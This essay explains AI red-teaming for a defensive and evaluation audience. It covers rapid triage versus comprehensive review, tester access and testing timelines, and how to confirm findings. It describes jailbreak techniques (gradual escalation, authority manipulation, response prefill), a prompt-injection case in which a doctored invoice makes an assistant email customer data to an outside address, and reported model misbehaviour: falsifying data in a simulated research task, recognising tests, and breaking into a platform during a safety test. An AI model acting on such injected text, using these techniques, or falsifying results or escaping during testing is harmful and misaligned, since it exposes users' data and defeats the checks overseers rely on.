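# Rapid Red-Team Triage and Comprehensive Security Review of AI Systems

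## Two kinds of security testing for AI systems

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking a system, with permission, to find ways it fails. AI systems are red-teamed by the companies that build them, companies that buy them, government institutes and hired specialists. Rapid triage is a red-team test lasting hours to days, in which testers look for the serious weaknesses that are easiest to reach and rank them for follow-up. A comprehensive review takes weeks or months, combines several methods, gives the examiners deeper access to the system, and includes retesting after repairs. Triage can show what a moderately determined attacker would probably find first, but a company needs a review to learn much about what a patient attacker would find.

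### A three-day test

Suppose an insurance company is about to put a chat assistant on its website. The assistant runs on a language model from an outside developer, which makes the insurer the deployer: the developer builds the model, the deployer puts it to use. Customers can ask about their policies and upload documents, and the assistant can look up accounts and send emails. Shortly before launch the insurer hires two testers for three days. Their report has three entries:

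- They got the assistant to explain how to pad a damage claim, by spreading the request over several harmless-looking questions.
- They planted a line of text in a repair invoice. When a customer uploaded the invoice, the assistant emailed that customer's account details to an outside address.
- They spent most of the last day trying to log in as one customer and read another's records, and failed.

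The padded claim and the leaked account details are plainly problems, and the insurer can start work on them. The failed attempt is harder to use because a manager in a hurry will take it to mean that other customers' records are safe, which the testers did not say.

The padded-claim trick is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts for abuse. If one trick had worked on requests about weapons, malware and fraud, the testers would have had a universal jailbreak, which is one that works across many different prohibited requests. Testers set different thresholds for "many", so readers learn little from the term unless they know the number used.

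The doctored invoice is a prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as a web page or a file, make it act against its user. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), lists direct prompting and indirect prompt injection as separate classes of attack on generative AI. For a deployer, the main difference is that the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection, and may have done nothing more than open a document.

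Whether either finding matters to the insurer depends on its threat model, a statement of who might attack, with what resources, and what harm they seek. In a similar case described by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an AI office assistant can read and send email and reach private company data. An attacker who knows something about the system plants instructions that make the assistant email the data out. CSET uses the term "threat model" a little more broadly than the definition above, since it also covers a chatbot that gives false legal advice to people who mean no harm. Under both definitions, the threat model determines which attacks are in scope and what counts as a bad result. CSET compares this to a bank testing its vault. A bank worried about cat burglars gives its red team rope and lockpicks, while a bank worried about people who talk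 their way in gives its team personnel files, and neither team will learn much about the other danger. The insurer's testers played a stranger with a web browser, so their findings don't cover a dishonest claims handler with a staff login.

They also worked with black-box access, so they could see only the product's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access would have given them some internal information, perhaps the written instructions the insurer gives the model or the scores its filters assign. White-box access covers the system's internals, including the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The trade publication SC Media noted, in covering an earlier edition of NIST's guide, that black-box attacks need little or no knowledge of the model or its training data. Almost anyone can therefore attempt them. Black-box testing isn't necessarily the most realistic, though,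 because an outside attacker may have months to work out what a tester with three days could ask for. Giving testers more access is one way to make up for the shorter time.

### What computer security already distinguishes

People who test ordinary computer networks have long had separate names for jobs of different depth. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a NIST handbook (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), first distinguishes testing, which means working hands-on with a system, from examination, which means reading its documents, settings and logs.

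The quickest kind of test is a vulnerability scan, in which an automated tool probes each machine and compares the responses with a database of known weaknesses. Scans produce many false alarms, and they catch only what Scarfone and colleagues call surface vulnerabilities, those that exist independently of others. Scarfone and colleagues also warn that the individual risk ratings may give an assessor false confidence, because several weaknesses that a scanner rates as low risk can add up to a serious one. The closest equivalent in AI is a tool that runs a fixed list of attack prompts against a model and prints a score.

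In a penetration test, people imitate real attackers and try to chain weaknesses together until they reach something valuable. This gives some idea of how sophisticated an attacker would have to be. The work is labour-intensive, and time is usually limited. Scarfone and colleagues point out that this often narrows the scope of testing, whereas real attackers can take as long as they need. The insurer's three-day exercise is closest to a short penetration test.

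Long adversary simulations are a different kind of test. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out detailed rules for them at banks and other financial institutions whose failure could do wide damage. Specialists first gather intelligence on who might attack the institution and how, which typically takes about four weeks. The institution then picks at least three attack scenarios, and the testers carry them out against live systems without the knowledge of nearly all its staff. This active phase must last at least 12 weeks, a minimum the Commission based on experience with an earlier European framework, so that testers have enough time to go through every stage of an attack. If they get stuck, a small group inside the institution can give them information or access, called a "leg-up", to reach the next stage. Afterwards, attackers and defenders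 replay the whole attack together, and the institution must give its supervisor a repair plan with a root-cause analysis for every finding. According to the Commission, a conventional penetration test often looks at one system in isolation and so misses how an attack on an entire organisation's people, processes and technology would unfold.

A longer attack can still miss vulnerabilities. According to the NIST handbook, covert exercises, which are run without the technical staff's knowledge, do not check every control or find every vulnerability, and the testers normally get in through the most rudimentary weakness available. A team with twelve weeks can follow a few paths a long way but may still leave others unexplored. Examination fills part of that gap, because a reviewer reading configurations can spot a bad setting that no attacker happened to try. A comprehensive review therefore has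 to combine methods, and extending a three-day attack to three months would not produce one.

An audit is different again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes audits as formal reviews of a model's performance and impacts, or of an organisation's compliance with standards and policies. A compliance audit needs a standard to check against, which a red team can do without. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) repeats a warning from earlier security writers that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about possible vulnerabilities. That seems right, because engineers who expect a pass or fail mark have a reason to withhold the doubts a red team would like to hear.

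### Where the comparison with software fails

Much of this carries over to AI systems, but at least three things do not.

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal on one try and a full answer on the next. If an attack works one time in ten, a tester who tries it once will probably miss it. Testers therefore often report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts judged successful under a stated set of requests, tries and grading rules. Changing any of these changes the rate. According to Bengio and colleagues, the outcome is also significantly affected by who is on the red team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model can use. They cite research questioning whether red teaming gives reproducible results. They also report that models now more often distinguish test settings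 from real use, a problem few testers of ordinary software face.

Repairs are also less final. Rewriting a faulty line of ordinary software often removes the bug, but a model's tendency to answer disguised requests isn't contained in one line. NIST notes that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind cryptographers can sometimes give, and that developers adopt defences because they appear to work in practice. Those defences may fail against a new attack. If the insurer blocks the exact series of questions its testers used, another series may work just as well. Some findings can be fixed like ordinary bugs, though. The insurer could stop the assistant from emailing anyone except the account holder, which would close the leak to outside addresses however the invoice was worded.

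Success can also be harder to identify when testing an AI system. A penetration tester knows when they have reached the administrator's account, but deciding whether a paragraph of advice on insurance claims is harmful takes judgement, and judges make mistakes. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator, describes human reviewers who reach a "saturation point" after about 20 hours and automated classifiers that mistook pictures of belly buttons for sexual content. Using another AI model as the judge is quick and increasingly common. CSET examined 18 tools that can run tests directly against a model and found that more than half included AI scorers, but it found no discussion in the documentation of how reliable the scores were. Test results may therefore miss successful attacks and count some largely harmless outputs as successes.

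### Finding a weakness and ruling one out

One working attack is enough to prove that an AI system has a weakness, but proving that it has none would mean ruling out every possible attack, and nobody can try every sentence, document and image that a person might feed to a chat assistant. CSET (2025), writing after a workshop on AI testing, makes the same point about red teaming and concludes that its results are a snapshot under specific conditions. Bengio and colleagues add that an absence of identified risks does not imply that the risks are low, and that bugs frequently escape detection, particularly when red teams have limited access or resources. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that red teaming is empirically effective at identifying vulnerabilities, but that red teams sometimes miss them.

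A null result, meaning a test that ends without a successful attack, is some evidence that security measures work, as when the vault stays shut in CSET's bank example. The strength of that evidence depends on how good the burglars were, what they carried and how long they stayed, and for AI systems it is partly a statistical question. Null results from short tests are also weaker evidence because the testers may have covered too little. Feffer and colleagues found that testers with little time sometimes kept returning to the same area because it a produced harmful outputs easily, which left harder areas unexplored. The insurer's testers at least spent most of a day on customer records. If they had spent all three days on padded claims, the lack of findings about the records would have been almost no evidence that the records were secure.

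This asymmetry also applies to long reviews. They leave fewer types of attack untried and add other kinds of evidence, but an examiner who finds nothing after three months still cannot certify that the system has no vulnerabilities.

### One name for both

The phrase "red teaming" obscures most of these differences. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace it from Prussian war games of the early nineteenth century, where red pieces stood for the enemy, through American military simulations of the Cold War. They argue that it originally meant questioning a whole plan, starting with whether the plan was a good idea, and that AI companies have narrowed it to finding flaws in finished models. Participants at CSET's workshop generally took it to mean adversarial testing, but CSET notes that some practitioners also count safety tests in which nobody plays an attacker.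 Others use the term interchangeably with elicitation, which aims to find out the most a model can do, not whether its safeguards hold.

Official definitions have not settled what red teaming involves. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, since revoked, called it "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer and colleagues observe that this leaves open which flaws to look for, who should take part, with what resources, and what should happen to the results. The term also doesn't imply any particular amount of work. Ofcom says an exercise can be one person checking a handful of harms or a large team covering a comprehensive set. Its worked example, a fictional test of a chatbot for content about eating disorders, takes 143 person-days, compared with the six the insurer bought.

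Feffer and colleagues describe the habit of offering red teaming as an answer to every regulatory worry as security theatre. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) takes up the idea, treating announcements of red teaming as partly a way for companies to show that they have concerns under control. The criticism is fair when applied to the announcements but weaker when applied to the testing itself, because Feffer and colleagues had only six publicly reported exercises to examine and accept that companies may do effective work in private.

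For a deployer, the more ordinary danger is that people honestly misunderstand what red-teaming means. A promise to "red-team this AI model for safety", as CSET points out, describes an attempt to measure how safe the model is, but people often hear it as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards. The insurer's managers could truthfully tell their board that specialists red-teamed the assistant whether the testing took three days or three months. The board can't tell the difference unless the managers add how long the testers had, what access they were given and which attackers they imitated.

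## Choosing how long and how deeply to test

The length of a test is the easiest fact to give a board, but by itself it is a poor guide to how thorough the test was. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide the depth of an outside evaluation into access to the model, information about it, and time. They assume that staffing stays constant, so that extra days always bring extra expert hours. Real tests vary in staffing too, and in how much the testers are free to run, so it makes sense to ask about six things:

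- Calendar days, from first access to the deadline. Testers need spare days to repair tests that broke, and to write new ones once they have seen how the system behaves.
- Skilled hours. Five days can mean one generalist, or a team of six that includes a virologist.
- Computing budget, which limits how long automated attackers can run and how long the model can work on each task.
- Number of queries. A developer can cap these however much money the testers have.
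- Access level, from black-box to white-box.
- Information from the developer, such as the instructions the model runs under, the safeguards around it, earlier test results and known weaknesses.

### Two tests of one week

Suppose the insurer wants another week of testing before its chat assistant goes live, and two firms make offers. The first would put one tester on the public website for 40 hours. The site accepts 50 messages an hour from each visitor, so the tester could send at most 2,000. The second firm would use three testers and ask for a private copy of the assistant without that cap. It would also ask for the model's written instructions, a list of what the email and account tools can do, and a view of which filter blocked each message. The second firm would also run an automated attacker that would send another 100,000 messages over the week.

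The first firm would probably miss a weakness that appears once in 10,000 messages, while the second would see it about ten times. The second firm would also know whether the model refused a failed attack or a filter blocked it, and could adjust the next attempt accordingly. The cheaper test's one advantage is that it runs on the real website, while a private copy may differ from what customers get.

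Tests of the most advanced models differ in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes three days of testing by Apollo Research, an independent group that looks for scheming, meaning that a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. For two of those days, Apollo had high-throughput access and could read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. This allowed 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, in which Astra falsified data 17 times, and 20,000 control runs. Despite the large number of queries, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way, partly because the window was short and partly because Astra often remarked in its reasoning that it was being tested (in about 41% of samples at one reasoning setting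 and 51% at the highest). Apollo would have needed time to build tests that the model did not recognise, since more runs of the same tasks would not have solved that problem.

OpenAI's own automated red-teaming of Astra had very different resources from Apollo's test. One measured part used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 processor, and the attackers could see Astra's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies. With 1,000 such processors running at once, that much work would take a little over eight days, which is not much longer than Apollo's test.

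The computing budget also determines how much of a model's ability a test can reveal. When OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a web browser without human guidance, it took 29 hours to produce its first working attack, so a tester who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. The attacked build turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours.

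Some of these components can partly make up for others. Charnock and colleagues give the example of log-probabilities, the model's own figures for how likely each possible next word is. A tester who can read them doesn't have to estimate the same odds from hundreds of samples, so a short test produces more reliable numbers. But more documents are of little use to a team without the time to read them, and some components have no substitute. A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, is very hard to find from outside, even with the full training data.

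Overall, they judge that evaluators with one to three weeks can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities. In that time, a team can use existing attack tools and public test sets, but it usually can't design new methods or rerun tests that failed. They base this judgement on evaluators' accounts of their work rather than an experiment comparing short and long tests, but it fits what Apollo reported about Astra.

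### How long outside testers have had

Developers sometimes publish how long outsiders had with a model before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects these statements from system cards and evaluators' reports. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so exact figures are worth checking against the original card. METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, confirms the GPT-4.5 entry. The most recent entry comes from TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, which relays a newspaper report that TNW did not verify.

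The other testers in the table are the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI); its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); and SecureBio, which runs biology and biosecurity evaluations.

| Model and release | Tester | Documented time before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | METR; miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card), three weeks (METR) | miclchen |
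| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | Three working days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | miclchen |
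| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | Three days | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | None | TNW |

The two figures for o3 probably agree, since 15 working days make three weeks. Other entries may overstate how long testing lasted. miclchen points out that access seven days before launch doesn't mean seven days of testing, and CAISI says its one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5 included at least two to three days of red-teaming. Many developers have published no durations, so the table may not be typical of the industry.

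Apollo received a first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and it decided to give no formal assessment. With Astra, Apollo published its numbers with a warning that they proved little. Publishing gives readers more information, but it helps them only if they read the warning. Declining is safer when a developer or a newspaper is likely to shorten the result to "Apollo tested the model and found little".

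In July 2026, some testers told reporters that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. The table is consistent with this from GPT-5 onwards but can't prove it, because the models and testers differ from row to row. Short testing windows aren't new, since METR had only six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024.

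Axios also reports that researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and usage caps on that connection stop them from running large evaluations in the time they have. The tests are also growing more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, was asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test. Building it responsibly would have meant buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

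Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed these problems to developers granting access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Chan told Axios. METR's work on GPT-5 gives his claim some support. METR did the work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the public report. METR says no other report on its website required such approval.

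Government testers also depend on permission. Mythos 5.1 was reportedly the first major model that a developer had withheld from UK AISI before launch. Anthropic gave no reason, though its system card covering the model cites outside testing by METR. Later that month, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get the two companies' next models either. The cause seems to have been at least partly political. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Telegraph story that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release, but had now withdrawn the request.

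### What the standards ask for

The best-known minimum is 20 business days. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, states that this period "is appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, states that at least 20 business days are often necessary when the system is substantially new.

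None of the testing periods in the table is that long. METR first got access to GPT-5 exactly four weeks before its release. That would be 20 business days if the access lasted until launch, but miclchen found no public information on whether it did.

Much of the rule's value is that it is easy to check, but it covers only calendar days. A developer could follow it and still give outsiders one slow, shared connection and no documents. AEF-1 partly addresses this because it also calls for sufficient technical access. According to Charnock and colleagues, it recommends that evaluators get the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), information about training, internal test results and known vulnerabilities, where relevant.

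Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to make such requirements more concrete. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information, and they suggest it for minor updates or low-risk models. AL2 provides grey-box access and substantial information, for releases with a significant jump in capability. AL3 provides white-box access and comprehensive information, which might suit a model whose release depends on the results. Even AL1 gives evaluators at least 20 business days, so most of the tests in the table would be too short to meet it. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 today. AL3 is more speculative, since no outside evaluator appears to have had white-box access to a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private.

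Those levels describe what goes into a test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead defines four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit provides. They apply to audits of whole companies, including how a company secures its models and makes safety decisions. At the lower levels, an auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest level, the auditor can rule out that the company has deceived them in any way that matters.

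They describe the first level as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for advanced AI generally. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies and consider the top two not yet feasible. A three-day red-team test would presumably not reach the first level, though it was not meant to be an audit.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should state the assumptions behind each finding, and that a finding should lapse automatically when a key assumption stops holding. This applies to tests of any length. They warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, the software around it or its users change. The insurer could write in its report that the results hold only until someone changes the model or gives the assistant a new tool.

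### Testing before the model is finished

All the windows above fall just before release, and some evaluators think this is the wrong time. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, wrote in a post that Axios quotes. He argues that a capable model with bad aims would do damage earlier, during training or internal testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test, which lends his argument some support.

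Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external evaluators should work inside the company with the same access as employees. A test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on the company as on the model, for instance on whether the company monitors every internal use.

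This seems right for developers whose models can do serious harm before anyone outside uses them. But testing before release would still be needed, since further training can change a model's behavior after an evaluator has examined it. Apollo also has an interest in the outcome, as one of the groups that would do the work.

The first attempts also show that a long engagement can still be limited. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's part as six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with "scoped rules of access" and the right to explain publicly what limited their work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they gave less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had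 promised in September. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo was saying by early December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly so much that Apollo could not reach a conclusion on the pilot's main questions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that such schemes might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

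### The case for speed

The main advantage of a short test is that its findings can arrive before the decision they concern. If the insurer launches on Friday, it can still keep the email tool switched off because of a rough report on Wednesday, whereas a thorough report in three months will describe a leak that customers have already suffered. The results of a long test can also be out of date before it ends. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change a good deal in the 20 business days before release, leaving the evaluators with results about a version that nobody will use. Longer tests also take up more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. These are better reasons to start early and report in stages than to test less.

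Giving outsiders access to a model is also a security risk. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts in a Google-supported project. Their paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, lists seven categories of risk, including theft of the model, stolen login details, accidental exposure and access that persists. An evaluator who learns how a filter works has information an attacker would want. Even log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design.

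Hurel and colleagues favour proportionate, time-limited access and rank the dangers by how deep the access goes and how sophisticated the attacker is. This suggests developers have more reason to be careful about giving access to a model's internals than about allowing a second week of ordinary queries. Charnock and colleagues think existing measures, such as keeping the model on the developer's servers and closing accounts automatically, can probably handle most of the risk.

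### Setting the depth of a test

A sensible procedure starts from the decision and leaves the number of days until near the end.

1. Write down the decision, its date, and which findings would change it. If no finding would, the test can wait until there is a decision it could affect.
2. Work out what can be undone. A company can switch off a chat assistant in minutes, and a developer can add filters to a model that runs on its own servers. Nobody can recall open weights, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model and retrain it to drop its refusals.
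3. Estimate the worst harm that the attackers in the threat model could plausibly cause before anyone noticed and reacted.
4. Set all six components to match, and spend first on whichever one would hold the testers back. Rare failures call for more queries, and prompt injection calls for information about the tools. Hidden behaviour calls for access to internals.
5. If there isn't enough time, make the decision smaller. The insurer could open the assistant to a few hundred customers, or launch it without email.

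The table applies this to four decisions. The depths for developers roughly follow the access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose, but those for a company deploying someone else's model are only rough guesses. Twenty business days would be too long to spend on a small change to a chatbot.

| Decision | If it goes wrong | Reasonable depth |
|---|---|---|
| Small update to an assistant that only answers questions | The company restores the old version the same day | A few days, black-box, including every attack that worked before |
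| First launch of the insurer's assistant, with account lookup and email | The insurer can switch it off, but leaked records stay leaked | One to two weeks, grey-box, mostly on prompt injection and other customers' data |
| Release of a much more capable model on the developer's servers | The developer can restrict or withdraw it, after some misuse | At least 20 business days, grey-box, several specialist teams |
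| Release of open weights for a model that could help with weapons or major cyberattacks | Nobody can withdraw it | More than 20 business days, white-box, including attempts to train the safeguards away |

By this scale, the insurer's original three days of testing were too few for an assistant that can read accounts and send email. They were still useful because the testers found the invoice attack before launch, so the insurer could leave email switched off during a longer test.

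## Running a rapid test and confirming its findings

Suppose the insurer has launched its chat assistant with email switched off. It now wants to know whether it can switch email on for a few hundred customers, and it has one tester for five days. A rapid test like this has six steps. The hours below are rough guesses at how one tester might divide their time in a two-day or five-day test.

| Step | Two-day test | Five-day test |
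|---|---|---|
| Fix the threat model and the question | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Freeze the version and settings | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Send unmodified requests as a baseline | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Try known classes of attack | 4 hours | 9 hours |
| Adapt the promising ones | 5 hours | 14 hours |
| Reproduce and log | 4 hours | 8 hours |

The biggest share of the extra time goes to adapting attacks, since software can send the known ones quickly. The last step takes at least a fifth of the time in both versions. Testers who keep attacking until the final hour will report successes that nobody has checked.

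### Before the first attack

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) describes what Microsoft's AI red team has learned since 2021. Its first lesson is to start from a possible real-world harm and work backwards to the attacks that would cause it. For the insurer, the harm is that a customer's data leaves by email. A good question for the week would be whether a stranger who controls one uploaded document can make the assistant send a customer's data to somebody else. Asking whether the assistant is secure would be too broad, because nobody can answer that in five days.

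Knowing what the model can do also saves time. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a small model may not understand text in an unusual encoding, in which case testers don't need to try attacks that rely on that encoding.

The tester then has to choose between breadth and depth. *Red-teaming*, a practitioner's essay, gives a cybersecurity example in which a team could spend all its time testing whether a model will help with one kind of deceptive link and learn nothing about phishing sites or malware, or sample every kind of attack and understand none of them well. In triage, testing broadly usually makes sense until the tester finds a weakness. The insurer's case is an exception because the decision depends on one tool and one kind of harm.

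Freezing the version means recording what is under test: the model and its version, the system prompt, the tools, the filters, the limit on answer length and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is). A developer may update a hosted model midweek, and sending the same few prompts every morning is an easy way to notice the change.

Which version to freeze depends on what the test is meant to find out. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) compares the options. Testing an early model without safeguards can show developers its capabilities, but tells them little about how safe the product will be. The released product has every safeguard in place, including the enforcement of usage rules, but by then the public is already using it. The insurer should test a copy with all its filters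 and tools switched on, including email.

Testing only the model is a common mistake. In one Microsoft operation, the team extracted private user data by combining several weaknesses in a product, and the final step used code that the product itself ran. In another, an outdated component in a video-processing service, unrelated to the AI model, let an attacker reach internal systems with a crafted file. Conversely, an attack that works on the bare model may fail against a product with good filters.

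Next, the tester establishes a baseline by sending the prohibited requests without disguising them. The model may answer some of them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that some models answered certain malicious requests directly, so an attacker would not have needed a jailbreak.

A baseline also helps test whether the requests are actually harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a large earlier study in which models complied with 31% to 52% of 160 supposedly harmful requests without being attacked. Many of the requests were innocent, so the high compliance rates didn't show that the models were unsafe. One request asked about the subscription model of adult websites. Of ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one clearly did.

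### Known attacks, then adapted ones

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend trying simple techniques first. In their experience, these often work as well as methods that need access to a model's internals, and real attackers are more likely to use them. A tester might try a few examples from each of the main classes: role-play, false authority, encoding or translation, gradual escalation over several messages, and instructions hidden in documents. Free tools such as Microsoft's PyRIT can run many of these tests overnight.

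If no known attack works in a rapid test, the result shows little more than that the system blocks those attacks, which is not enough to call it robust. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Attacks designed for each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the prompt injection defences let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but over 95% of the attacks that an automated search had adapted to them.

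Nasr and colleagues deliberately put no tight limit on computing power. A tester with five days can't match that, but can use the same basic loop on a small scale: propose some variants, see how the system responds, keep the best and revise them. Partial successes, such as an answer that starts to comply and then breaks off, or a reply that the model produced but a filter caught, show where to look.

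It helps to decide in advance when to give up on a line of attack. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes an automated testing framework with such stop rules and reports the total number of exchanges as a measure of effort. A human tester could use a cruder rule, such as dropping any approach after two hours without progress.

The log should let somebody else repeat every finding. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI asks its outside testers to record the full exchange, the type of harm, the level of risk and their reasons for choosing that level. The log should also include the version, the settings and the number of tries, including failed ones, because successes alone are not enough to calculate a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues found that they often could not correct flawed comparisons afterwards without very detailed logs, and they had to run new experiments for their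 own case study. Because a good log contains working attacks, the insurer should restrict who can read it.

### Three and a half hours with DeepSeek-V4-Pro

In May 2026, the AI safety organisation FAR.AI published a very quick test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) assumed a low-skilled attacker with access to the model through DeepSeek's API. They sent the model requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and terrorism.

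The model refused every direct request in the baseline test. The testers then tried three classes of attack: a public jailbreak made for an earlier DeepSeek model; authority manipulation, in which the attacker claims special permission; and response prefill, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply.

| Attack class | Attacker's time | Success rate | What the attacker must control |
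|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak, reused unchanged | About 15 minutes | 100% | The user's message |
| Authority manipulation | About 45 minutes | 99.6% | The user's message and the system prompt |
| Response prefill | About 150 minutes | 99.6% | Both of these and the start of the reply |

Success rates were between 98% and 100% in every area tested. The first attack alone showed that the safeguards didn't hold, but the other two were worth the extra time, about three hours, because they showed that blocking one well-known jailbreak would not fix the problem.

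The last column matters most to a deployer. If the insurer had built its assistant on this model, customers could type only into the chat window, so the public jailbreak is the only attack they could use in the form that FAR.AI tested. The insurer could also respond to some extent by adding its own filters, which nobody can do for copies that other people have already downloaded.

Struppek and colleagues do not report how many requests they sent, how many times they tried each one or who judged the answers. The gap between 99.6% and 100% therefore means very little and is a poor basis for ranking the three attacks. But their main conclusion doesn't need that precision, because the safeguards would still have failed most of the time even if the judge had been wrong about a third of the successes.

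### Confirming a success

The simplest check is to repeat the attack in a new conversation under the same settings. If the doctored invoice works 14 times out of 20, the insurer has a leak that attackers can reliably reproduce. An attack that works once in 20 tries is also a real finding, since an attacker can upload 20 invoices, but the report should state how often it worked. If the attack never works again, it may have depended on something earlier in the original conversation, which testers can look for in the log.

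The tester should then vary the request. For the invoice, the tester could change the customer, the type of document and the wording. For a jailbreak, the tester should try other prohibited requests, including some in other categories. The results show whether the weakness is narrow or the jailbreak is universal, and how much the engineers have to fix. The report should state how many requests succeeded, for example 18 of 30 across three categories.

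The test also needs a judge to decide whether each output is really harmful. If the judge is an AI, its mistakes matter most when the safeguards are good, because few attacks succeed. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attacks succeed. A judge that catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures will report about 59 successes, of which about 50 are false. One remedy is to use several judges. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) passed every apparent success to five AI models from different companies and counted it only if at least four agreed. This should remove many isolated errors, but not those the models share.

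Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AI judges work well for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech, but used human experts for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand. The insurer could ask one of its fraud investigators whether the advice on padding a claim would get past the company's own checks. Anyone can confirm the email leak by checking whether the message arrived at the outside address.

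A model can also comply but give answers of little use, because some attacks make it less capable. Testers can measure this loss by asking harmless questions of similar difficulty from the same field, with and without the attack, and comparing the scores. Using harmless questions also spares them from producing dangerous text just to grade it. FAR.AI found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding under attack. UK AISI also checks for this loss, and reports universal jailbreaks that drew out answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

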